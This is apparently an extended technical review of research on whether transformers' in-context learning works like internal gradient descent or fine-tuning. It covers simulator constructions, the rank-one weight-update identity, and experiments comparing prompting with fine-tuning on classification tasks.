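No single setting reaches the headline accuracy of 76.4%. Even picking the best setting for each task would give only 75.2%, so the researchers presumably also picked settings for each random selection of examples, as they did with the learning rate. If they chose them by accuracy on the test inputs, the headline figure is somewhat too high. That would affect the comparison with the unchanged models, which had no learning rate to tune, more than the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which had its own learning-rate search.

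The last row of the table is the most relevant to in-context learning because it matches how an ordinary language model receives examples, all in one prompt with no words marked as labels. Internal training improved accuracy there by only 0.1 to 1.4 points. The gains are also small with calibration, where accuracy averages 62.4 to 62.6%, against 62.2% for the unchanged model. The larger gains came from placing the examples in separate inputs or restricting the loss to label words. This simulator can't identify the label words itself, though a trained one might learn to.

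One fixed setting did produce a clear gain in Single mode. Four steps on the top three layers with the label loss raised accuracy from 68.6% to 73.2%. But a single step on all 12 layers, which most closely matches the construction's advertised purpose of fine-tuning a whole language model, barely changed accuracy. With calibration, the same single step works much better, reaching 69.8% against 57.6% for the unchanged model without examples. It is the best of the calibrated settings, and the one Panigrahi and colleagues highlight.

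### From a hand-built simulator to a trained model

Panigrahi and colleagues' results show that a transformer of moderate size can hold and fine-tune a useful language model if someone sets its parameters for that purpose. The researchers wrote the simulator's parameters by hand and inserted weights from an existing pretrained model. They did not train the simulator, so we can't infer from its accuracy whether training would produce anything similar. They also conclude that large pretrained language models are "capable of performing intricate subroutines", and suggest that such models could benefit from a similar internal training procedure, but these claims are broader than their results support.

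The construction and OPT-1.3B both have over a billion parameters and both average about 75% with 32 examples, but this doesn't show that they work alike. In effect, the comparison is between a small fine-tuned model and a larger prompted one. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, an Alignment Forum post that criticises two earlier papers on the hypothesis, points out that two models can have the same loss and the same predictions without running the same algorithm. Here even the accuracies differ on individual tasks. Without calibration, OPT-1.3B scores 89.8% on SST-2 and the construction 73.7%. With calibration, OPT-1.3B leads by 28 points on MR and trails by 34 on Subj.

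OPT-1.3B also has too few layers and too small a hidden size to run this construction. Even if each internal layer took only one simulator layer, the three runs through OPT-125M's 12 layers would take 36 layers, and OPT-1.3B has 24. The construction's hidden size is 3,072, four times that of its internal model, while OPT-1.3B's is 2,048. A more compact construction might fit, or OPT-1.3B might train a smaller internal model, but a similar parameter count isn't evidence for either.

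The construction weakens the argument from size, because it lowers the number of parameters known to be enough to train a modest language model internally from trillions to under 2 billion. Panigrahi and colleagues calculate that a simulator would need 10.8 billion parameters to run, differentiate and update OPT-1.3B, and 21.8 billion for OPT-2.7B, or about eight times the size of the internal model. At that ratio, a model the size of GPT-3 would have enough parameters for an internal model of about 20 billion. Size alone therefore no longer rules out the hypothesis, though having enough parameters for a mechanism is very weak evidence of having the mechanism.

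The construction also answers one of the complaints in *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, that regression on pairs of numbers doesn't show how a prompt such as "What is the capital of Germany?" could become a problem for gradient descent. If the internal model is itself a language model, the loss is next-token prediction on the prompt, and the prompt doesn't need to be translated into regression.

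Another of the post's objections still stands. A language model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, so the examples in the prompt mainly tell it which task to perform. The same could be true of the classification tasks. OPT-125M can often tell a good review from a bad one before it sees any examples. Adding examples lowers its accuracy, and calibration, which doesn't learn from the examples, recovers almost 12 of the lost points. Better accuracy after a few gradient steps could therefore come largely from correcting the model's choice of label words.

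To connect the construction to existing models, researchers would need to find something like it in trained parameters. Wu and colleagues proved that the approximation error of their construction for deep ReLU networks can be made as small as desired and that the internal gradient descent converges, but this result is also about parameters chosen by hand. Panigrahi and colleagues say that their work offers limited insight into existing pretrained models. They also had not examined what biases a single gradient step might introduce into the internal model.

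### Harmful text as training data

The construction strengthens the safety concern that harmful text in a prompt could fine-tune an internal model, because that model could now be large enough to write something dangerous.

However, internal fine-tuning adds no expressive power. The simulator's parameters are fixed, so it computes one fixed function from prompts to outputs. Any output it produces after training its internal model is one that this function already assigns to some prompt.

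This means a model cannot exceed the limits of its own architecture by training another model inside itself. It is less reassuring about safety testing, because developers can try only a small fraction of possible prompts, and a model that learns from long passages of harmful text might behave well on all the short prompts in a test. But in-context learning poses this problem whatever mechanism produces it, so developers would have to test long harmful prompts even if no language model contained an internal model.

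Training the internal model on most of a Wikipedia passage lowered perplexity on the remainder by about 3%. A similar shift towards harmful text would be slight, though more training steps or a larger internal model could have a stronger effect. The updated weights are activations, so they disappear when the model finishes processing the input, and the next user's prompt starts from the original internal model.

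## Treating the context as a change to the transformer's own weights

A simulator can keep the internal model's starting weights in its own parameters, so its activations only need to represent the change that the prompt makes to those weights. In the most literal version of this idea, the internal model is the transformer itself, and the question is what change to its weights would have the same effect as the prompt.

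*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact answer in a few lines for a single transformer block (an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer).

### The rank-one identity

Suppose that the attention layer outputs the vector $a$ for a query token on its own, and $a + d$ when the context precedes it. The feed-forward layer starts by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. We want a change $U$ to that matrix that makes up for removing the context:

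$$(W + U)\,a = W(a + d)$$

The term $Wa$ cancels, which leaves $Ua = Wd$. Since $a^{\top}a = \|a\|^2$, one solution is

$$U = \frac{W d\, a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

The rest of the feed-forward layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the block's output is the same. $U$ is an outer product, so it has rank one and its output is always a multiple of $Wd$.

For example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

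With the context, the feed-forward layer computes $W(3,1) = (3,4)$. To get the same result without it, we calculate $Wd = (2,2)$ and $\|a\|^2 = 2$, so

$$U = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W+U)\,a = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

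The only condition is that $a$ isn't zero. Other matrices work, such as one with rows $(2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, but Dherin and colleagues prove that $U$ has the smallest sum of squared entries. One can also convert only part of the context, for instance by moving the worked examples into the weights and leaving an instruction in the prompt.

Real transformer blocks have a skip connection, which adds the attention output to the feed-forward output. The context therefore also affects the block's output without passing through $W$. To correct for this, Dherin and colleagues add $d$ to the feed-forward layer's final bias. This part of the "weight update" is the context's effect on the activations, copied into a parameter.

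### Successive tokens as steps of gradient descent

Dherin and colleagues also describe reading the prompt as a kind of training. Let $W_i$ be the changed matrix that replaces the first $i$ tokens of the context. They write the move from each matrix to the next as a gradient step:

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla L_i(W_i), \qquad L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top}W), \qquad h = \frac{1}{\|a\|^2}$$

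The trace multiplies the matching entries of $\Delta_i$ and $W$ and adds the products, so the gradient of $L_i$ is always $\Delta_i$, whatever $W$ is. Since $\Delta_i$ is defined as $-(W_{i+1} - W_i)/h$, the equation would hold for any sequence of matrices. The numbers 3, 10, 1 are "gradient descent" in the same sense, with a learning rate of 1 and losses of $-7w$ and then $9w$. Neither loss has a minimum or measures how well anything fits the data. The gradient of the regression loss used earlier, by contrast, depends on the current error and shrinks as the fit improves.

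In a revised version of the paper, Dherin and colleagues accept that the gradient-descent form is algebraic. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, make the stronger claim that these updates "are not merely algebraic rearrangements". Their derivation doesn't support this, because it also builds each loss from the change that the loss is supposed to explain. For the feed-forward layer's output matrix, even the step for the first context token uses an activation computed from the full context, but a real learning process couldn't use tokens that come later.

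*Learning without training* reports experiments on small transformers trained on linear regression. In the first, the researchers compared a one-block transformer's loss when given the examples and the query with its loss when given only the query and the changed weights. The two losses agreed at every checkpoint during training, which confirms the identity. The identity has to hold whether or not the network has learned regression.

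A second experiment measured how much $U$ changed with each additional example, averaged over 100 trials. The changes shrank towards zero, which the researchers interpret as gradient descent converging. However, softmax attention computes a weighted average, and averages change less as examples are added anyway. If the weights are roughly equal, the 50th example moves the average by only about a fiftieth of the distance between that example and the previous average.

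The third experiment compared the changed weights with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the feed-forward matrix on up to 50 examples of a new regression task, one at a time, and measured the error on a test query after each step. The error fell in a similar way with $U$, though the curves differed. By the identity, the error with $U$ is the transformer's ordinary in-context error, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning and in-context learning both improve with more data. It also compares a matrix fine-tuned without access to the query to one calculated for that query.

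### Gemma and other modern blocks

The correction for the skip connection needs a final bias, which many recent language models don't have. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore worked out the identity for Gemma, a family of language models from Google. A Gemma block computes

$$v + m \odot f(W_{\text{gate}}\,z,\; W_{\text{up}}\,z)$$

Here $v$ is the vector after attention and its skip connection, and $z$ is a normalised copy of $v$. Two matrices multiply $z$, and $f$ combines the results and normalises them again. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each entry of the result by the matching entry of $m$, a learned vector of scales.

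Each of the two matrices gets a rank-one change of the same form as before, with the normalised vectors in place of $a$ and $a + d$. These changes make $f$ output the same vector $h$ as it would with the context. The scales then absorb the rest. If the context changes $v$ to $v_C$, entry $i$ of $m$ has to increase by

$$\frac{(v_C - v)_i}{h_i}$$

This requires that no entry of $h$ is zero, and entries close to zero can require very large changes to the scale. If $h_i$ is 0.001 and the context raises $v_i$ by 0.5, the scale has to increase by 500.

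To convert a whole network, Goldwaser and colleagues first run it with the full context and record every layer's output. Then they work from the bottom layer up, calculating the weight change that makes each layer reproduce its recorded output without the context. The method saves no computation because it has to process the full context first.

The researchers tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and on Falcon-7B. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot, and the 4-billion-parameter model also received an image. For every generated token, they calculated new weights that replaced both the prompt and the output so far. In 32-bit arithmetic, the changed Gemma model chose the same token as the original every time. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, the 1-billion-parameter model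 matched the original on 87.5% of tokens. A more stable version of the method, which mostly changes another matrix and uses the scales only for a small remainder, raised the match to 100%. Falcon, which has no normalisation after its feed-forward layer, matched on every token in both formats.

The general theorem covers any block in which changing the feed-forward part's parameters can compensate for any change in that part's input and can also add any desired vector to its output. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-2 all qualify. A block that normalises its output and multiplies it by fixed scales does not qualify, because its output has a maximum size, which the attention layer's contribution may exceed. Goldwaser and colleagues say that no real architecture has this problem.

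### What the identity proves

The identity is exact and applies to real language models, but we can infer little about learning from it, because it holds for any two vectors $a$ and $a + d$. It holds even if the weights are random and the context is gibberish. Dherin and colleagues point out that attention isn't needed either, since a recurrent network would work just as well. They conclude that in-context learning may depend less on the details of attention than on the ability of ordinary neural networks to convert changes in their input into changes in their weights, but networks that learn nothing from their context have this ability too.

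*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends this result by giving a separate weight change for every position in the sequence, and confirms the formula on a five-layer transformer. The changed block receives only the query token, yet it reproduces the original block's output at any chosen position, including positions that hold a different token. The algebra is therefore general enough to replace one token with another, as well as to replace a context.

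The weight change is also specific to one query, whereas a fine-tuned model uses the same weights for all queries. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that a second query gives $a' = (1,-1)$ and that the context shifts it by the same $d = (2,0)$. The correct result is $W(3,-1) = (3,2)$. But $Ua' = (0,0)$, so the matrix calculated for the first query gives $(1,0)$, the same result as with no context. $U$ likewise adds nothing for any other vector perpendicular to $a$, and for $2a$ it adds twice the intended amount.

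$U$ also does not show where in the network any learning takes place. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would reproduce the output. In theory, changing the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context, but in practice this runs into numerical problems. They spread the changes over all the layers to keep each one small. Innocenti and Achour compared the changes for the last token across layers and found no consistent pattern in their directions at any stage of training.

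Both groups at Google acknowledge some of these limits, though they also describe the weight changes as implicit fine-tuning. Dherin and colleagues suggest that this mechanism "may be the reason why LLMs can learn in context", but they call their setting a toy model and note that the theorem covers only the first generated token. Goldwaser and colleagues say that being able to convert a context into weights doesn't imply that the transformer runs such a learning algorithm. They claim, correctly, that their method gives an exact way to inspect how a prompt affects a model.

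### Testing for one model behind many queries

Comparing the weight changes for different queries gives more information than any single one. Take the regression prompt used earlier to illustrate the attention head that performs a gradient step, with examples $(1,0)$ labelled 2 and $(0,1)$ labelled −1. One step gives the weights $(1,-0.5)$, which predict 0.5 for the query $(1,1)$ and 1.5 for $(1,-1)$. If the feed-forward matrix simply reads out the prediction, the rank-one formula gives these changes (leaving out the label entry, which is zero):

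$$\frac{0.5\,(1,1)}{2} = (0.25,\,0.25), \qquad \frac{1.5\,(1,-1)}{2} = (0.75,\,-0.75)$$

Each contains only the part of the true weight vector that lies in the direction of the query. So even when a transformer does fit an internal model, we can't recover that model from a single query.

Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, combine the changes for many queries into one matrix by least squares. If $\delta_i$ is the effect that the change must have on query vector $a_i$, the best single matrix is

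$$M = \Big(\sum_i \delta_i\, a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The solution is unique only if the second sum has an inverse, so the queries must span the input space. For the two queries above, the formula gives $\tfrac12(2,-1) = (1,-0.5)$, the same weights as the gradient step. These weights also give the right prediction, 1.5, for a third query, $(2,1)$.

Testing whether a single linear change serves all queries requires more queries than the hidden size, because with a hidden size of 768, some matrix will fit any 768 linearly independent queries perfectly. Goldwaser and colleagues report that the combined matrices can capture the effect of complex prompts well enough to generate several tokens, which suggests that the context affects different queries in partly the same way. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the shared change minimises a loss.

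Linear attention does have an exact change that works for every query, the fast-weight matrix described earlier. Dherin and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Chen and others (not the chain-of-thought construction described earlier) that the existing weights of a standard linear-attention transformer can't absorb this matrix exactly. Chen's group added bias terms to the attention layers to hold it.

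### The memory needed for a real gradient step

A gradient step on an internal model gives a weight change that serves all queries, and storing it is often cheaper than storing the weights. For each linear layer, the gradient on $n$ tokens is a sum of $n$ outer products, so the layer's output after the step is

$$W_0\,x + \sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input for training token $t$ and $e_t$ is the error signal from backpropagation, multiplied by the learning rate. The simulator can keep $W_0$ in its parameters and compute the sum with linear attention. It has to store only the pairs $(x_t, e_t)$.

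For a 768-by-768 matrix, each pair takes 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, while the matrix has 589,824 entries. The pairs therefore take less space than the matrix when there are fewer than 384 tokens. With 100 tokens, they take about a quarter of the space.

The same calculation works for a whole internal model with 12 layers and a hidden size of 768. Each layer has four 768-by-768 attention matrices and two 768-by-3,072 feed-forward matrices. The query, key and value matrices take the same input, so the simulator needs to store that input only once.

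| Part of the internal model | Weights | Numbers to store per training token | Tokens at which both take equal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square matrix | 589,824 | 1,536 | 384 |
| One layer | 7.1 million | 12,288 | 576 |
| All 12 layers | 85 million | 147,456 | 576 |

A transformer layer can attend only to the vectors that reach it, so the simulator has to carry all the pairs forward until it uses them. Error signals reach the internal model's first layer last, and the next forward run starts with that layer, so the simulator must hold the pairs for all 12 layers at once. In the largest GPT-3 model, the vector at each token has 12,288 entries, exactly enough for one internal layer.

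Making the vectors 12 times longer would be a poor solution, since a single square matrix of that width would have 22 billion parameters. The simulator could use extra positions instead. At a width of 768, it would need 19,200 of them for 100 training tokens, which is far fewer than the roughly 110,000 needed to store all the weights but still a lot for a short text.

At the opposite extreme, *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* trained a small image classifier for 3,000 updates with 128 images each, which produces 384,000 pairs per layer. For the classifier's 800-by-800 middle layer, the pairs contain 614 million numbers, 960 times as many as the weights. Storing only the change helps with a few steps on a short text but becomes wasteful for long training.

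### What storing only the change doesn't save

The simulator still has to calculate the error signals. To pass an error $e$ backwards through a linear layer, backpropagation multiplies it by the transposed matrix $W_0^{\top}$. A standard transformer layer can't multiply by the transpose of one of its own matrices, so the simulator needs a transposed copy of $W_0$ among its parameters. It also has to pass errors back through the internal model's attention and normalisation.

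After the first step, the backward run has to use the changed weights too. The stored pairs are enough for this, with inputs and error signals swapping roles:

$$W_0^{\top}e + \sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t\,(e_t \cdot e)$$

Leaving out this correction would make the second step wrong, as happened when the network with one hidden unit kept its starting weights.

Each step's error signals depend on the weights from the previous step, so the simulator can't calculate steps in parallel and still needs more layers for each one. Each step also adds another $n$ pairs. With four steps and 96 tokens, the pairs for a square matrix already take as much space as the matrix itself.

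The components of such a design are well known, but *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* doesn't build a transformer that calculates the pairs, and both Giannou and colleagues' machine and Transformer in Transformer store the weights themselves. None of them gives a working example of a simulator that stores only the change to a deep internal model's weights.

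## Whether in-context learning in language models behaves like fine-tuning

In the strongest version of the hypothesis, the internal model is the language model itself, and the examples in a prompt change its behaviour as a short round of fine-tuning would. Anyone with access to the weights can test this by fine-tuning the model on the same examples and comparing the results. Dai and colleagues first made this comparison in 2022 and reported similarities, but two groups disputed their conclusion the following year.

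### From attention to "meta-gradients"

Dai and colleagues start from the identity used in the hand-written constructions: a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as its starting weights plus linear attention over the training examples. They apply it in reverse. Take an attention head in a language model, drop the softmax, and separate the tokens $x'_i$ of the worked examples from the tokens $x_j$ of the query's own text. The head's output for an attention query $q$ is then

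$$\Big(\sum_j (W_V x_j)(W_K x_j)^{\top} \;+\; \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^{\top}\Big)\,q$$

The first sum is the matrix the head would apply without examples, and the second is what the examples add. A gradient update to a linear layer is also a sum of outer products, so Dai and colleagues treat the second sum as a weight update and call the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients".

This last step is only an analogy. In a real gradient step, the vector that takes the place of $W_V x'_i$ is an error signal, which is zero for an example that the model already predicts perfectly. The derivation doesn't connect the values $W_V x'_i$ to an error or a loss. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) restates a later theorem that extends the equivalence to softmax attention, but there the gradient step updates a separate "reference model", not the language model. The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore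 depends on the experiments.

### Four measures of similarity

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. The tasks were to classify sentiment or subjectivity (SST-2, SST-5, MR and Subj), news topics (AGNews), and whether a premise supports a statement (CB). Each prompt held up to 32 examples. To keep fine-tuning close to in-context learning, they changed only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt. They chose the examples and the learning rate by validation accuracy.

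Their first measure starts with the queries that the model answers incorrectly without examples but correctly after fine-tuning. It counts how many of these the model also answers correctly with the examples in its prompt.

The second compares changes in the attention layers' outputs. If $h_0$ is a layer's output at the last token without examples, $h_{\text{ICL}}$ the output with examples in the prompt and $h_{\text{FT}}$ the output after fine-tuning, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

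$$\cos\big(h_{\text{ICL}} - h_0,\; h_{\text{FT}} - h_0\big)$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the changes point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Dai and colleagues rescaled each $h$ to length 1 before subtracting, which turned out to affect the result.

The third measure tests whether, with examples in the prompt, the attention scores that the last token gives to the other tokens of the query are closer to those of the fine-tuned model than to those of the original. The last measure ranks the tokens of the examples by how much attention they receive and uses Kendall's rank correlation to compare this ranking with one computed from the fine-tuned model.

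| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Value for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also makes | 85.6% | 89.4% | None given |
| Similarity of changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention scores to the fine-tuned model's | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 for the original model's |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

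Most of these similarities are weak. A cosine of 0.186 is an angle of 79 degrees, which is close to perpendicular. A Kendall correlation of 0.193 means the two rankings order about 60% of token pairs the same way, where chance would give 50%.

The first row has no baseline, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. With examples in its prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gets 92.7% of all SST-2 queries right, so it isn't surprising that it also gets 91.8% of the queries that fine-tuning corrected. (The comparison is slightly unfair, since queries that the model first got wrong are probably harder than average.) The measure also leaves out the queries that prompting corrects and fine-tuning doesn't. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on SST-2 from 70.5% to 73.9%, while prompting raised it to 92.7%. Over the six datasets, the smaller model averages 55.4% without examples, 64.2% after fine-tuning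 and 75.5% with the examples in its prompt. The two procedures are therefore not equivalent in the strict sense of giving the same answer to every query.

Dai and colleagues offer further support. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which adds a decaying average of past gradients to each step, so they added a decaying average of past values to attention. In language models with 350 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also makes attention favour recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models, so the gain doesn't depend on the values being gradients.

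### What untrained models score

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that the second measure is flawed, because rescaling the outputs before subtracting them can make unrelated changes look similar.

A small example shows how. Let the original output be $(1,0,0)$. Prompting adds $\sqrt3$ to the second entry and fine-tuning adds $\sqrt3$ to the third, so the two changes are perpendicular and should score 0. Both new outputs have length 2, and rescaling them gives $(0.5,\,0.87,\,0)$ and $(0.5,\,0,\,0.87)$. Subtracting the original leaves

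$$(-0.5,\;0.87,\;0) \quad\text{and}\quad (-0.5,\;0,\;0.87)$$

and the cosine between these is 0.25. Rescaling shrank the first entry in both cases, which created a shared change that neither procedure had made. This spurious score is higher than either of the averages that Dai and colleagues reported, though smaller changes produce smaller spurious scores. Without the rescaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

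The third measure compares the attention scores themselves instead of how they changed, so the result depends heavily on how much fine-tuning changed the model, which the learning rate controls. Deutch and colleagues replaced it with the cosine between the change in scores from in-context learning and the change from fine-tuning.

They then applied the corrected measures to models that can't learn in context. One had entirely random weights, and another kept only the trained embeddings and normalisation parameters. In-context learning emerges through training, so any similarity in these models must come from the architecture or the measure. Averaged over the five datasets with scores for all three models, the results were:

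| Model | Change in attention output | Change in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and normalisation only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Training makes no difference to the similarity in attention outputs, which removes most of this measure's support for implicit fine-tuning. Perhaps some similarity is unavoidable because both procedures run the same examples through the same network. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models generally score higher than trained ones, but the trained model has the higher average for attention scores. It is well ahead on SST-5 (0.31 against 0.05 for the untrained model) and slightly behind on MR. Their criticism therefore still leaves a modest similarity in how attention shifts, although this could have many causes.

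### Gradients from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also argue that a transformer can't fine-tune itself during a forward pass because information would have to flow from later layers to earlier ones. In a 24-layer network, the gradient for layer 3 depends on the error at the output and on every layer from 4 to 24. But when layer 3 processes the query, it can attend only to vectors that layer 2 produced. It can't use the later layers' results for the examples, even though the examples come earlier in the prompt. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint layer causality.

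The objection applies to a transformer that trains a copy of itself with the same layers in the same places. It doesn't apply to linear regression, whose gradient needs no later layers, or to a small internal model whose forward and backward passes both fit inside the larger network, as in Transformer in Transformer.

To see whether a modified claim would do better, the researchers designed a version of gradient descent that respects the constraint. It converts each layer's output $\hat h^{\ell}_i$ at token $i$ directly into a prediction of the next token, using the projection $U$ that normally follows the last layer. The loss adds up the errors of all these early predictions:

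$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \mathrm{CE}\big(U(\hat h^{\ell}_i),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

Here $t_{i+1}$ is the next token and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Each term's gradient changes only the weights of that term's layer, so no layer needs information from the layers above it.

This layer-causal version resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary gradient descent did. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores, though both similarities fell on AGNews.

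Deutch and colleagues don't claim that language models use this algorithm. The scores are still low, and they suspect that the improvement may come partly from the layer-causal method's much larger updates. The layer-causal method also doesn't closely approximate ordinary fine-tuning, since the cosine similarity between their updates is only 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets.

### Do real weights look like the constructions?

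Shen and colleagues questioned the other source of support, the hand-written constructions and the small transformers trained on regression. Their first objection was that language models rarely see lists of input-output pairs in training.

Shen and colleagues also compared real weights with the constructed ones. In von Oswald and colleagues' design, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size. Shen and colleagues counted the entries close to zero in LLaMA and in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and found far fewer. They also followed GPT-J from training step 310,000 to step 380,000. Its weights kept changing while its ability to learn from examples stayed about the same, which they take as evidence that this ability doesn't depend on one special set of weights.

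Neither finding is strong evidence against gradient descent. Rotating the token vectors and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the constructed head's computation unchanged, but the matrices then contain hardly any zeros. Many different sets of weights can therefore implement the same algorithm, and a network could move between them during training. The findings do show that the constructions don't literally describe LLaMA or GPT-J, though nobody had proposed that they did.

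### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues' main theoretical argument is about the order of the examples and does not require access to the model's weights. If two procedures always give the same outputs, reordering the examples must affect both equally. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but the order of examples in a prompt does affect a language model's answers. In-context learning is therefore not gradient descent on the full set of examples, whatever the size of the internal model.

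The argument is valid but narrow, as Deutch and colleagues point out, because gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time. Suppose the prompt is "1 → 2, 1 → 4" and the internal model is $\hat y = wx$ with $w = 0$ and a learning rate of 0.5. Averaging the gradients gives $w = 1.5$ in either order. Taking one example at a time gives $w = 1$ and then $2.5$, but reversing the order gives $2$ after each step. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their models one example at a time, so their version of the claim already allowed for order effects. The causally masked networks that Ding and colleagues analysed are also sensitive to order.

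The question is then how sensitive each method is to the order of examples. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews examples in ten random orders and measured how much its probabilities varied across the whole vocabulary. They did the same after fine-tuning with full gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (which updates on small batches), and Adam. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning with any of the three. Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results.

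However, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples, measuring every 20 passes, and the results became less sensitive to the order of the examples as training went on. Dai and colleagues had made only one pass. Order should matter most after a single pass, which Shen and colleagues didn't measure. Their experiment is good evidence that in-context learning doesn't behave like prolonged fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that it doesn't behave like a few sequential steps.

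### Comparing output distributions

Models with the same accuracy can still make different predictions, so Shen and colleagues compared the probabilities the models assign to possible next tokens. They used LLaMA-7B on AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE (a task like CB with two labels), with one, two, four or eight examples. One measure was the share of the ten most probable tokens that two models have in common. Another was the cosine similarity between the probabilities of the shared tokens, reduced when few tokens are shared. As a reference, they compared in-context learning with itself after reordering the examples.

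In-context learning agreed with itself more than with fine-tuning on both measures. It was also usually more accurate and improved faster as the number of examples grew. The gap was about as large in three smaller models, the smallest being GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters.

Part of the gap comes from fine-tuning going badly with so little data:

| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 512 examples |
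|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

SST-2 and RTE have two labels each, so with eight examples the fine-tuned model did no better than guessing. It could score below 50% because any token in the vocabulary counted as an answer. Shen and colleagues attribute this result to overfitting and say that fine-tuning needs 512 examples to match what prompting achieves with a few. They suggest that prompting mainly helps the model recognise a task it can already do. If so, prompting should probably need far fewer examples than learning the task would.

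A control experiment makes the low overlap harder to interpret. The researchers compared fine-tuned versions of LLaMA that differed only in learning rate and number of training passes, and most pairs also had little overlap. They conclude that fine-tuning changes a model drastically. But the result also means that in-context learning could match one fine-tuned model poorly and another better.

### An unspecified internal model

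Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that these experiments tested the wrong internal model. Deutch and colleagues themselves point out that Dai and colleagues use "gradient descent" to mean changing the language model's weights, while von Oswald and colleagues use it to mean changing a small function fitted to the prompt, so evidence against the first version does not count against the second.

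Shen and colleagues tried to cover the second by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single LLaMA layer, taken either from the last four layers or from the middle of the network. This matched in-context learning no better than fine-tuning the whole model did. They chose the value matrix because it holds the starting weights $W_0$ in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, and they say that testing every possible subset of the parameters is computationally infeasible. Even testing every subset might miss the internal model, since its weights could exist only in the activations. The internal model might also be trained on a different loss from the language-model loss they used.

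This reply makes the hypothesis hard to test, because if researchers can choose the internal model, the loss and the optimiser after seeing the results, almost any behaviour will fit some combination. The identity of Dherin and colleagues is an extreme case, because it gives a weight change for any effect of any context. Shen and colleagues concede that their target, an equivalence that holds for every pretrained transformer and every task, may be too strong, but they don't know which restrictions would make it reasonable. To make the hypothesis testable, researchers have to specify the internal model, loss and optimiser in advance. For instance, they could fit the learning rate on prompts with four examples and then predict the model's outputs on prompts with eight.

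Many such algorithms learn more from examples they predict badly. In gradient descent, this happens because the step is proportional to the error. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Zhou and others that looked for this pattern, known in research on human language as the inverse frequency effect. Rare examples influenced language models more than common ones. This supports some form of error-driven learning, but a Bayesian learner would also revise its beliefs more after a surprising example, without taking any gradient steps.

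### Can a gradient step imitate a prompt?

In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) asked the reverse question and tried to train a model so that one gradient step on a text would have the same effect as putting that text in its prompt. Their method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, takes one gradient step on a passage and then answers a question without the passage in its prompt. The outer loop adjusts the model's starting weights so that these answers match those of the original model with the passage in its prompt.

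The most informative result here comes from the model before this special training. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, it answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in its prompt but only 47.3% after a gradient step on the passage. If reading a passage were equivalent to that gradient step, the two figures would match. The experiment used only one step with a fixed learning rate, so other forms of fine-tuning might give results closer to those from prompting.

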